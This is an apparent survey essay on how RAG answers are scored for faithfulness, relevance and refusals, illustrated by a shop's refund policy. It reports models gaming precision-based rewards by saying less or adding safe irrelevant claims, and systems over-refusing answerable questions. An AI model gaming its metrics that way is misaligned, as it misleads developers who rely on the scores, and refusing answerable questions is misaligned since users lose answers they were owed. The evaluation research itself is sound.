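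| Measure of relevance | Requires completeness | Penalises unneeded content | Requires correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Es and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, prompt | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Snowflake, TruLens prompt | Yes | No | Gives 0 if "confidently FALSE" |
| *ragR* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Demo* | No | Yes | No |
| *RAG-TESTER* | No | No | No |
| *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* | Unclear | Yes | No |
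| *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Researchers may define relevance carefully but then measure something else because they lack the right data. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) defines relevance as including only essential and appropriate information, and treats completeness separately. But human ratings of answer relevance were not readily available for RAG, so for that task the paper measures the relevance of the retrieved context instead, under the same name.

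Correctness seems to be the worst thing to add to a relevance score, because faithfulness and factuality checks already measure it. Completeness and redundancy fit better, since both depend on what the customer asked, but combining them into one number hides which fault the answer has. A score of 0.5 on the *ragR* scale could mean that the system left out half the answer or that it gave the whole answer and then added unnecessary material, and a developer would fix these problems in opposite ways.

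### Questions that are hard to score

The simplest hard case is an answer to only half of a two-part question. A customer asks, "Can I return the coat that arrived last week, and how long will the refund take?" The system replies, "Yes, you can return it within 30 days of delivery." In Groenendijk and Stokhof's terms, this is a partial answer to the combined question, because it rules out every possibility in which the customer can't return the coat but leaves the refund time open. *Response Relevancy*, a page in Ragas' current documentation, gives a similar example of low relevance, in which the question asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer gives only the location. But the reply about the coat would get 0.5 from *ragR*'s raters and a score between 0 and 3 under the TruLens prompt. The ARES prompt allows only yes or no and requires the answer to cover every part of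 the question, so the verdict should be no. Under the criteria in *Demo*, the reply would be relevant and lose marks only for comprehensiveness. This last treatment is the most informative for the developer, since the system did understand what the customer wanted.

An indirect answer can be just as useful as a direct one. Suppose a customer asks whether a jacket can be refunded but doesn't say whether they bought it in the sale, and the system replies, "Not if you bought it in the sale." The reply rules out neither yes nor no, but it gives the customer an easier question, which they can probably answer by checking the receipt. Groenendijk and Stokhof call this an indirect answer, and they admit that their formal definition of relevance wrongly excludes it. A scale that lowers the score for indirectness, as *ragR*'s does, would penalise the system for not knowing something that only the customer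 can find out. It makes more sense to lower the score when the system had the information for a direct answer and didn't give one.

Ambiguous questions are harder, because a reply can completely answer one reading and ignore another. "What is the time limit for a refund?" could refer to the customer's 30 days from delivery to return something, or the shop's 5 working days to pay after the return arrives. According to *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a system that picks one reading leaves the user's intent unresolved, at least if it can recognise the other. The paper separates ambiguity in the question from ambiguity that a particular model can recognise. If the shop's search step returns only the sentence about 30 days, the system may not recognise that the question has a second reading.

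The shop's system could ask the customer which they meant, but models seldom do this even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026). A clarifying question also doesn't rule anything out, so a judge looking for an answer may well give it a low score. The system could instead answer both readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) pairs each answer with its interpretation, because "30 days, or 5 working days" would only confuse the customer. Since there are only two short answers here, the system should give both and label them. A judge that penalises unneeded content has to recognise that the second answer is there because of the ambiguity.

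A question can also contain a false assumption. A customer asks, "When will I get the refund for my sale jacket?" The reply "Within 5 working days of the return's arrival" has the form the customer wanted but misleads them. "You won't get one, because sale items can be exchanged but not refunded" gives no date but is much more helpful. Philosophers call the assumption a presupposition, meaning something that has to be true for the question to have a true answer. Cross and Roelofsen call a reply that denies it a corrective answer, and note that most theorists don't count this as a direct answer. A relevance judge that applied those theorists' definition literally would score the misleading reply higher.

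*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a judge prompt with the opposite rule. A response gets 1 if it corrects or rejects the assumption or suitably reframes the question, and 0 if it carries on as though the assumption were true. But the researchers give their judge both the false assumption and the correct information, which a shop won't have ready for every question.

Questions with false presuppositions are common enough to matter. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. The sample is small, and they warn that the share may be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where users know less. Models often fail to object to these presuppositions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning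 Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models available in late 2025 on questions built from about 13,000 claims and worded with different degrees of confidence. Even models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims.

But rewarding corrections too freely creates a different problem. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check the assumptions in questions about cancer, using web search, it rejected 96 of 100 false ones but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. They scored various methods from 1 to 5 on questions with false presuppositions ($V_F$) and on ordinary questions ($V_T$), and weighted the results by how often each kind occurs:

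$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

On this score, simply answering the question did better than any of the methods designed to catch false presuppositions, because those methods made too many ordinary answers worse.

A relevance judge can keep correctness out of the score without having to determine whether the assumption is false. It can count any denial of an assumption as addressing the question, and the faithfulness check can test whether the context supports the denial. If the system wrongly tells someone with a full-price coat that they won't get a refund, the reply is relevant but unfaithful. The misleading promise of a refund within 5 working days is harder to detect, because its words come straight from the policy. Only a faithfulness check that covers what the reply implies about the jacket will catch it.

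Finally, the customer may ask the wrong question. Suppose they ask, "How many days do I have to send back the jacket I bought in the sale?" and their earlier messages show that they hope for a refund. "30 days from delivery" is a complete answer, but the customer may pay for postage before learning that the shop will only exchange the jacket. "Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded" tells them what they most need to know, but it doesn't answer their question. The best reply gives the 30 days and then the warning. The warning is redundant if we strictly count what the question requires, but Grice judges an answer by what the purpose of the conversation requires, so he would fault a reply that left it out. A judge that sees only the last message can't apply Grice's standard, because the customer's purpose is in the earlier ones.

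## How an answer can pass one test and fail the other

The customer asked, "Can I get my money back for a jacket I bought in the sale?" Here are four replies the shop's system might give.

| Reply | Does the policy support it? | Does it address the question? |
|---|---|---|
| "No. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded." | Yes | Yes |
| "Orders may be returned within 30 days of delivery, and refunds are paid to the original card." | Yes | No |
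| "Yes, as store credit within 14 days." | No | Yes |
| "Delivery is free on orders over £50." | No | No |

The reply about store credit has the form the customer wanted, but the policy doesn't mention store credit or 14 days, and it rules out refunds on sale items. The reply about returning orders takes both of its claims from the policy but, read literally, doesn't tell the customer anything about the jacket.

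Most customers will take the reply as a yes, though, and on that reading it is relevant but unfaithful, because it addresses the question and the policy contradicts it. The reply fails one of the tests on either reading, as long as the developer uses the same reading for both. If the faithfulness judge checks only the literal words and the relevance judge credits what the reply implies, the reply passes both tests while misleading the customer about as badly as the invented reply does.

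A faithful reply that doesn't answer the question doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. If a customer asks when the shop opens and the system answers "Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded", the reply is faithful but obviously useless.

### Why neither score settles the other

The argument that the two scores are independent has four premises:

- Faithfulness compares the answer with the context.
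- Relevance compares the answer with the question.
- The context contains something that doesn't answer the question.
- The question has an answer that the context doesn't support.

A system can give a faithful but irrelevant answer by repeating something from the context that doesn't answer the question. It can also give a relevant but unfaithful answer by responding to the question with a claim the context doesn't support, so neither score determines the other.

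A faithfulness judge needs the question to interpret a reply such as "No", but the question does not affect whether the policy supports the resulting claim. A relevance judge does not need the documents unless the measure also requires correctness, as the ARES prompt does.

Most questions have at least two incompatible answers, and a consistent context can't support both, so at least one relevant answer will be unsupported. For example, the policy supports "no", so "yes" is relevant but unfaithful.

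The premise about the context is weaker because it depends on what the search step returns. Suppose the context were just "Sale items can't be refunded." Any faithful answer that made a claim would have to take it from that sentence, so it would be at least partly relevant. A refusal makes no claim about the policy and needs separate treatment. The scores are therefore independent only when context relevance is less than perfect.

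In practice, an answer can nearly always be faithful to its source without answering the question. To rule this out, every statement in the context would have to answer the question, not just every passage. The shop's policy is a single passage that answers the question about the jacket, but two of its three sentences don't answer it. A developer whose search step fetched only the right passage could still get the reply about 30 days.

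A faithful answer is also more likely to be irrelevant when the question is narrow. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a RAG system that serves the Danish National Encyclopedia. Its users' queries had a median length of 5.5 words, and many were bare topics such as "human anatomy". Almost any faithful statement from the article on anatomy addresses a query like that, whereas an answer to the question about the jacket can easily be faithful but irrelevant. The test queries they generated with a language model were longer, averaging 10 to 20 words. If those queries are also narrower, a developer who tests with generated questions may see answers pass one test and fail the other more often than they do for real users.

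Two tests can be logically independent and still usually agree. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, planned to report answer relevance in a large study of RAG designs, but left it out as "redundant with faithfulness" when the system wrote one-sentence answers. They don't give figures for this, but it is plausible because a single sentence has little room for irrelevant material, and the researchers had made sure that the collection contained passages with the answers.

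### Why faithfulness rewards saying little

Suppose an answer makes $s$ claims and the context supports $v$ of them, so that its faithfulness is $v/s$. If $v$ is at least 1, deleting an unsupported claim always raises the score:

$$\frac{v}{s-1} > \frac{v}{s}$$

Deleting a supported claim lowers the score if the answer also contains unsupported ones, but costs nothing if every claim has support:

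$$\frac{v-1}{s-1} \le \frac{v}{s}, \quad \text{with equality when } v = s > 1$$

The reply "No. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded. Exchanges are free." has a faithfulness score of 2/3. Deleting the last sentence raises the score to 1 and improves the answer. But if the system also deleted "No" and the part about refunds, the remaining "Sale items can be exchanged" would still score 1. The sentence "Orders may be returned within 30 days of delivery" would also score 1 on its own.

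A system that is unsure which of its claims have support has an even better reason to be brief. If claim $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being supported, the expected score of an answer with $n$ claims is the average of those probabilities, which can't be higher than the largest of them:

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n} \le \max_i p_i$$

If an answer makes three claims whose probabilities of being supported are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6, its expected faithfulness score is 0.83, but the safest claim alone would get 0.99. An all-or-nothing verdict penalises the extra claims more heavily, because the chance that all three are supported is only 0.53 if they are independent. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses such a verdict, and it guards against answers that leave out too much by disqualifying those that don't properly address the request.

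Models do learn this shortcut. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model rewarded only for factual precision, the share of its claims that are correct, learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. The study measured factuality rather than faithfulness, because it checked claims against web pages instead of a supplied context, but the score is calculated the same way.

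Giving credit for detail as well can reward answers full of facts that don't address the question. In one of Chen and colleagues' early experiments, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney, adding that it had few details about his work, and then giving many correct facts about immigration law. They also imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question, which would be accurate and detailed but useless.

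Their solution was a reward with three parts:

$$\frac{v}{s+1} + \lambda \log(1+v) + \mu B$$

The first part is precision with 1 added to the denominator, so one correct claim out of one scores 1/2, while fifty out of fifty score 50/51. The second part increases with each correct claim, but by less each time. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a judge model picks the answer over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. Across six sets of questions, the trained model's precision was on average 23.1 percentage points higher than the original model's, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts. The judge still picked its answers more than half the time.

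That result is encouraging, but Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, couldn't reproduce it with a tenth of the training. On biographies, precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They caution that this tests the reduced training budget rather than the method itself.

They also trained another model with the same method, and 36% of its biographies contained claims that were supported by evidence but irrelevant to the prompt. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method they tested that wrote long answers. A system can therefore raise its precision by adding safe but irrelevant claims, as well as by deleting risky ones.

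Levy and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by having a model answer 50 questions from the same passages under three different prompts. Answers averaged 40 tokens (word pieces) and scored 0.823 on faithfulness when the prompt asked for one short sentence, 62 tokens and 0.862 when it didn't mention length, and 249 tokens and 0.644 when it asked for detail. The researchers conclude that the short answers scored higher than the detailed ones entirely because they had fewer claims to check. But the score is an average, so if every claim were equally likely to have support, long and short answers would get the same score on average. The additional claims must have been supported less often, perhaps because the model ran out of relevant material in the passages and began adding its own.

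But longer answers aren't necessarily less faithful. In another comparison, the researchers used a prompt that told the model to cite a passage for each claim and to point out when the context was insufficient. The answers contained more claims than those from a one-sentence prompt, but their faithfulness was higher, at 0.774 compared with 0.613.

Telling a model to stay within the passages can also make faithfulness less useful for comparing systems. Bal and Puhan gave their model this instruction, and its average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with every search method they tried. They think the prompt may explain why the scores were so similar. With differences that small, a developer needs another measure to choose between the methods.

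### Counting what the answer leaves out

The deletion argument shows that a system could get a high score by saying little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Juan Santillana's study of Formula 1 data, measures how much models actually leave out.

Formula 1 publishes detailed timing data from which a program can work out when each driver stopped to change tyres, which tyres they used and where they finished. Santillana used 157 races to make 7,253 tasks. In a typical task, a model receives the data and must explain a decision, such as an "undercut", in which a driver stops before a rival to gain time on fresh tyres. The list of facts for an undercut contains the laps on which the two drivers stopped, the name of the move, whether it worked and how much time it gained.

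A language model extracts the claims from each explanation, and a program checks them against the data. Precision $P$ is the usual faithfulness score, and recall $R$ is the share of listed facts that the explanation gets right. The combined score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. Santillana compared six models on a sample of 207 tasks in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

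| Model | English: precision | recall | combined | Portuguese: precision | recall | combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
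| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

Santillana emphasises the Portuguese results, where Grok has the highest precision and the lowest combined score, while Claude has the lowest precision and the highest combined score. But Grok leads GPT-5.5 on precision by only 0.001, so a tiny change would have put GPT-5.5, which ranks second on the combined score, first on precision. In English, Grok has the best combined score and the second-best precision, but the English figures are harder to interpret because a content filter blocked about a third of the inputs for Grok and DeepSeek.

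The more robust finding is that a model's precision is a poor guide to its recall. In English, four models have precision between 0.81 and 0.87, but their recall ranges from 0.42 to 0.76. The figures also don't show that more precise models generally leave more out. Across the six models, the correlation between precision and recall works out at about 0.5 in English, −0.4 in Spanish and −0.8 in Portuguese, where a negative value means that models with higher precision tend to have lower recall. The Portuguese correlation is strongly negative almost entirely because of Claude, and excluding Claude brings it to about −0.1.

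Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, giving records of temperature, wind, sky and chance of rain to five of the models. In English, Grok again had the highest precision, 0.945, but mentioned only about half of the facts. DeepSeek had the lowest precision, 0.864, and the highest recall, 0.850. But in Portuguese, DeepSeek had the lowest precision and the lowest recall.

Perhaps the models left facts out because nobody had asked for them. To test this, Santillana told five models, in English, to state every fact the racing data supported. Mean recall fell instead, from 0.60 to 0.47. Most of the drop came from Grok, whose recall went from 0.84 to 0.27. The other four averaged about 0.55 before and 0.52 after, and two of them improved. Precision didn't fall for any of the five.

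A fault in the scoring could produce a drop like Grok's. Santillana warns that the software may record a zero when the claim extractor fails, and reports that this reversed a ranking in the study until a second round of scoring corrected it. It isn't clear whether the same thing happened here, but the experiment is better evidence that asking for completeness doesn't reliably work than that it backfires.

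The precision scores also miss some unsupported claims, because the program checks only the kinds of fact on its list. One model got a perfect score even though it named a driver and described a swing in the championship, neither of which was in the data it was given.

### Whether faithfulness and relevance pull against each other

Independence means that one score doesn't determine the other. A trade-off would be a stronger relation, in which raising one score tends to lower the other. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe a "fundamental tension" between faithfulness and answer relevance. They argue that an answer keeping strictly to the context may be poor if the context has little to do with the question, and that a highly relevant answer may have to go beyond it.

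Both of these arguments assume that the context doesn't fully answer the question. When it does, an answer can do as well as possible on both tests, as "No. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded" does. The tests conflict on a question such as who pays the postage for an exchange, which the policy doesn't cover. Unless the system declines to answer, it has to either say something that doesn't address the question or make up an answer.

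The best-known evidence for a trade-off comes from early search engines that wrote their own answers. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) collected responses to 1,450 queries from four of these engines in February and March 2023. Human raters scored each response's "perceived utility" from 1 to 5, based on whether it was "a helpful and informative answer to the query". They then checked how many statements were fully supported by their citations, and how many citations supported their statements.

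| Search engine | Citations that support their statement | Statements with full support | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

The correlation between citation accuracy and perceived utility was −0.96, but it comes from only four averages, and the utility scores differ by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale. The share of fully supported statements is closer to faithfulness, since an engine can cite one sentence accurately and leave the rest unsupported. This share's correlation with utility is about −0.5, or +0.96 without YouChat, but neither figure means much with so few systems. Perceived utility is also not quite the same as answer relevance, because a rater who hasn't yet checked the sources may find an invented answer very helpful.

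Liu and colleagues offer a believable explanation for the pattern. The engines often copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, and copied text is usually well supported, even when it doesn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Bing Chat's wording was also the closest to its sources, and it had the most accurate citations and the lowest utility of the engines.

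But ordinary search results for that question were mostly about biological evolution, so the engine had poor material. Support and utility were both higher when the material was better. For real Google queries that a passage of Wikipedia answers, 58.5% of statements had full support and utility averaged 4.59. For more open-ended queries from other sources, such as essay questions and debate topics, the figures were 47.8% and 4.43. This comparison has many more data points than the correlation, which has only one per search engine, and it is consistent with the idea that the conflict arises mainly when the context doesn't contain an answer.

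Even with good source material, the two tests may still conflict. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes human tests of seven systems that ranged from quoting sources to rewriting them freely. As the systems rewrote more, perceived utility rose by as much as 200%, while the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%. Users also took up to three times as long to check the citations. A sentence with a bad citation can still be faithful to the context as a whole, but rewriting probably carries some risk, since each change of wording can change the meaning. Direct quotations avoid that risk but often fit the question badly, because the source wasn't written to answer it.

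Levy and colleagues tested 450 combinations of RAG components, varying, for example, how documents were split, how they were searched and whether a model checked the answer before the user saw it. They measured retrieval quality by how highly the search step ranked the right documents. In the 113 combinations where they could compare retrieval quality with faithfulness, the two had almost no correlation (−0.01). Seven combinations had strong retrieval and weak faithfulness, and six had the reverse.

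This result suggests that a high faithfulness score is no evidence that the search step found the right passages, since a system can be faithful to the wrong ones. The finding is tentative because the researchers measured retrieval on 93 queries and faithfulness on a different 56, which could hide a real relationship. The study doesn't report a correlation between faithfulness and answer relevance.

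When Levy and colleagues enlarged the document collection from about 5,000 documents to 200,000, the retrieval score for one of their simpler designs fell from 0.860 to 0.789, but faithfulness rose from 0.739 to 0.793. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. They think a larger collection may contain more documents that can support an answer. They also suggest that the model may have written vaguer answers when the context was less helpful, because vague claims are easier to support. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the result is another example of a system raising its faithfulness score by saying less.

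None of this evidence establishes a general trade-off, and the three-part reward that Chen and colleagues used suggests that training can improve accuracy without making answers less helpful. But training cannot make the shop's system give an answer that is both faithful and complete when the documents don't cover the question, so the shop has to add a sentence about postage to its policy.

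## How refusals and "I don't know" should be scored

Suppose a customer asks who pays the postage on an exchange, the shop's policy doesn't include the answer, and the system replies, "I don't know." That is the right reply, and faithfulness and relevance differ most in this case. The reply adds nothing to the policy, so it can hardly be unfaithful, but it doesn't tell the customer who pays. Under the TruLens prompts that Snowflake published, a reply that admits not knowing gets the top groundedness score of 3 and a relevance score of 0.

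### How the choice of rule changes the averages

Other tools treat abstentions differently. If faithfulness is the share of claims that the context supports, a reply with no claims scores 0/0, so the developer has to decide whether to skip it, record 0 or record 1. TruLens seems to give abstentions its top score, but it first filters out statements that contain no facts. If the filter removes "I don't know", the judge has nothing to score.

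Ragas-style scoring measures relevance by having a language model write questions the answer might address and comparing them with the real question. If the model flags the answer as noncommittal every time it writes a question, the relevance score is 0.

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe SynCheck, which detects unfaithful sentences while a model is writing. They leave abstentions out of the faithfulness average and give them 0 for informativeness, which is the number of claims in a reply.

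*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with RAG systems, gives "I don't know" a 1 if the question is unanswerable and a 0 if it is answerable. An attempt to answer an unanswerable question also gets a 0. The benchmark uses these rules because its metrics, including a faithfulness judge, weren't designed for "I don't know" replies.

Now suppose ten customers write to the shop. The system answers seven of them, whose questions the policy covers. Those answers contain two claims each on average, and their average scores are 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.9 for relevance. The system replies "I don't know" to the other three customers. Two of them asked about postage, and the third asked whether the shop refunds sale items, which the policy does cover.

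| Rule | Faithfulness | Other score |
|---|---|---|
| TruLens prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | (5.6 + 3)/10 = 0.86 | relevance 6.3/10 = 0.63 |
| Supported share with 0/0 recorded as 0, and Ragas-style relevance | 5.6/10 = 0.56 | relevance 6.3/10 = 0.63 |
| SynCheck | 5.6/7 = 0.80 | 14/10 = 1.4 claims per reply |
| *MTRAG*, applied to faithfulness | (5.6 + 2)/10 = 0.76 | none |

The same ten replies can score anywhere from 0.56 to 0.86 on faithfulness, depending only on how the metric scores the three that make no claim about the policy.

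The rules also react differently when a system becomes more cautious. Suppose a new prompt makes the system refuse three more questions that it used to answer, and the remaining four answers are as good as before. TruLens groundedness rises from 0.86 to 0.92, and it would reach 1 if the system refused everything. Faithfulness under SynCheck's rule stays at 0.80, while the number of claims per reply falls to 0.8. The *MTRAG* score drops to 0.52 because the policy contains the answers to the three questions the system now refuses.

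Wu and colleagues' results show why their faithfulness score should be reported with the number of claims per reply. They had Llama 2 7B refuse to answer whenever SynCheck flagged any sentence of its answer as possibly unfaithful. Across six tasks, average faithfulness barely changed, from 0.607 to 0.613, but the number of claims per reply fell from 9.8 to 3.7.

### What a refusal claims

Unlike "I cannot help with that", the reply "The policy does not say" makes a claim about the policy that a judge can check. If a customer asks about postage, this reply is true and faithful, and the customer knows to ask a member of staff instead of rereading the website. If the customer asks about a refund for a sale jacket, the same reply is false and should get 0 for faithfulness, because the policy rules out those refunds.

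A judge using the TruLens prompt could easily miss this. The prompt has the judge write "ABSTENTION" in the space for supporting evidence when an answer admits not knowing, so a judge that reads "The policy does not say" as such an admission may score it 3 without checking the policy. The claim is also harder to check than most, because no single sentence shows that something is absent, so the judge has to read the whole context.

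If the search step returned only the page on delivery charges, the system has no basis for describing the returns policy. "I couldn't find this in the pages I searched" would be faithful, although the customer would still lack an answer that the shop has published.

Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, give an example of a false refusal. They tested several RAG systems on 100 questions about Korean regional policy reports, 10 of which had no answer in the reports. They told the simplest system to reply that the answer "cannot be confirmed in the retrieved material" if the passages didn't contain it. When asked to compare commuting times, it gave this reply in all three runs, even though the search step had found both passages it needed.

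That system correctly refused all 10 unanswerable questions, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. In about half of these mistaken refusals, it had retrieved at least one passage that the researchers marked as evidence. It had all of the marked evidence in only one case per run, so many of the refusals may still have been faithful to an incomplete context.

A system can also be right to refuse but give the wrong reason. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test for models that search in several steps, calls this a "pseudo-refusal" and doesn't count it as correct. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer and introduced faults, such as a missing fact or two conflicting revenue figures. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also identified the kind of fault. Among cases that called for a refusal, the best model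 met this standard in 73.0% of those with a single document and 47.4% of those with several. The models are now out of date, but GPT-4o's results show that a model can be much better at refusing when it should than at identifying the reason. It missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it picked the right reason just 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

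Some replies are partly refusals. Khoeurn and colleagues' own system, MARO, never simply declined an unanswerable question. When it was asked for a city's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, its reply stated that the figure wasn't in the material and then gave general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. Every claim in such a reply can be faithful, but the reader may take the older figures as an answer. MARO looks appropriately cautious if an evaluator counts the reply as a refusal, but reckless if it is counted as an answer.

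Khoeurn and colleagues therefore put these "hedges" in a separate category. They sorted replies by searching for stock phrases, and counted a reply as a clean refusal if it contained the standard refusal phrase and was under 400 characters. On unanswerable questions, this crude rule matched human reviewers' judgments about which replies were refusals in 67 of 80 cases, while the team's judge model matched them in only 45.

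### Whether a justified refusal is relevant

*Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, from the makers of the LLM monitoring tool Langfuse, argues that every refusal should count as not relevant, even when refusing was right. Otherwise, it warns, relevance scores will rise as a model becomes more cautious. For the shop's ten customers, if refusals got 1 for relevance, the average would be 0.93 with three refusals and 0.96 with six, so the score would improve as the system answered fewer questions.

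But a score of 0 penalizes the system for refusing when it should. The invented reply "The shop pays the postage" should score 1 on a relevance measure that ignores correctness, so a developer who chooses between prompts by their relevance scores will prefer the one that leads the system to make up a policy. The faithfulness score should prevent this, but if the program records the refusal's 0/0 as 0, the refusal gets the same faithfulness score as the invented reply.

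Langfuse has the better argument about what relevance means. "I don't know" rules out none of the possibilities that the question left open, so it isn't an answer. But relevance becomes misleading when a developer uses it to judge whether the system behaved well. Langfuse addresses this by recording refusals as a separate score, which at least lets developers see when refusals increase.

Another approach is to put a price on mistakes. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so the system should answer when $p$ is above 1/2. If a wrong answer costs $c$ instead of 1, the system should answer when

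$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a shop considers a false promise three times as bad as a correct answer is good, it would set $c = 3$ and want an answer only when $p$ is above 3/4. This score depends on correctness, so the shop would need reference answers to calculate it.

A scorer can also credit the wrong refusals if its test for a justified refusal is too simple. *Eywa* (2026), a paper on a memory system for AI agents, discusses a scorer that can reward a refusal when the retrieved text doesn't contain the exact words of the reference answer. If the shop's reference answer were "No refunds on sale items", a system could get credit for refusing to answer the question about the jacket, because the policy states the rule in different words.

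In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) show why it is useful to count refusals separately from hallucinations. They put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools, in the versions available in spring 2024, and graded the replies by hand. They labeled a reply "hallucinated" if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and "incomplete" if the tool refused or gave a correct answer without citations.

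Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, each a little over one in six questions, but 18% of Lexis+ AI's replies were incomplete, compared with 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's. When incomplete replies are excluded, the hallucination rate was about a fifth for Lexis+ AI and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. The third tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, hallucinated on a third of all questions and gave incomplete replies to 25%.

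The "incomplete" category is rather broad. It includes irrelevant answers, which Magesh and colleagues classed as refusals, and correct answers that lacked a citation. However, they counted a refusal as correct if the question rested on a false assumption about the law and the tool reported that it had found no pertinent sources.

### Judging first whether the context is enough

The shop can't tell from the number of refusals which ones were justified. A judge has to check whether the system had the information it needed to answer each question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, propose doing this before looking at the answer. By their definition, context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. The policy is sufficient for the question about the sale jacket but not for the one about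 postage, so only the refusal to answer the postage question is justified.

The definition doesn't require a reference answer. The context doesn't have to be true either, so an outdated policy can be sufficient. But a context that contradicts itself can be insufficient. If the search step returned both the current policy and an old page offering refunds on sale items, a refusal might be reasonable.

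To see whether a model could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. They included contexts that were closely related to the question but didn't answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of the labels. Searching the context for the reference answer matched only 81%, even though this method was given the answer.

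They then used Gemini's labels to study how models of the time behaved. The models abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

The leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from training, and others were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't refuse every time the context is insufficient. They trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the main model's confidence in its answer, and had the system abstain when the predicted risk of error was too high. This raised the share of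 correct answers among the questions the system answered by 2% to 10%.

When the context is insufficient, a correct answer counts as a success for accuracy but not for faithfulness. A correct reply about the shop's postage, for example, would be a lucky guess.

With sufficiency labels, an evaluator can report separate refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, as *Abstain-R1* (2026) does, instead of a single count of refusals. In the shop example, the system wrongly refused 1 of the 8 answerable questions and rightly refused both unanswerable ones. *Abstain-R1* also checks whether a refusal comes with a correct clarification, so "The policy doesn't say who pays the postage" would score higher than a bare "I don't know".

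*MTRAG-UN* (2026), a successor to *MTRAG*, still adjusts all its metrics for whether the question has an answer. This can affect a system's ranking considerably. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that entered a contest based on the benchmark and placed 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29 in the two tasks that involved writing answers. The paper attributes these results mainly to the system's lack of special handling for unanswerable questions.

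The mix of questions can matter as much as the scoring rule. In the Korean study, one simplified version of MARO scored 0.100 higher than the plain system for correctness on the 90 answerable questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. When the 10 unanswerable questions were included, it scored 0.037 lower than the plain system, because the plain system got full credit for refusing them. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer who compared only the averages would have picked a different system each time. A test set should therefore contain roughly the same share of unanswerable questions as real customers ask.

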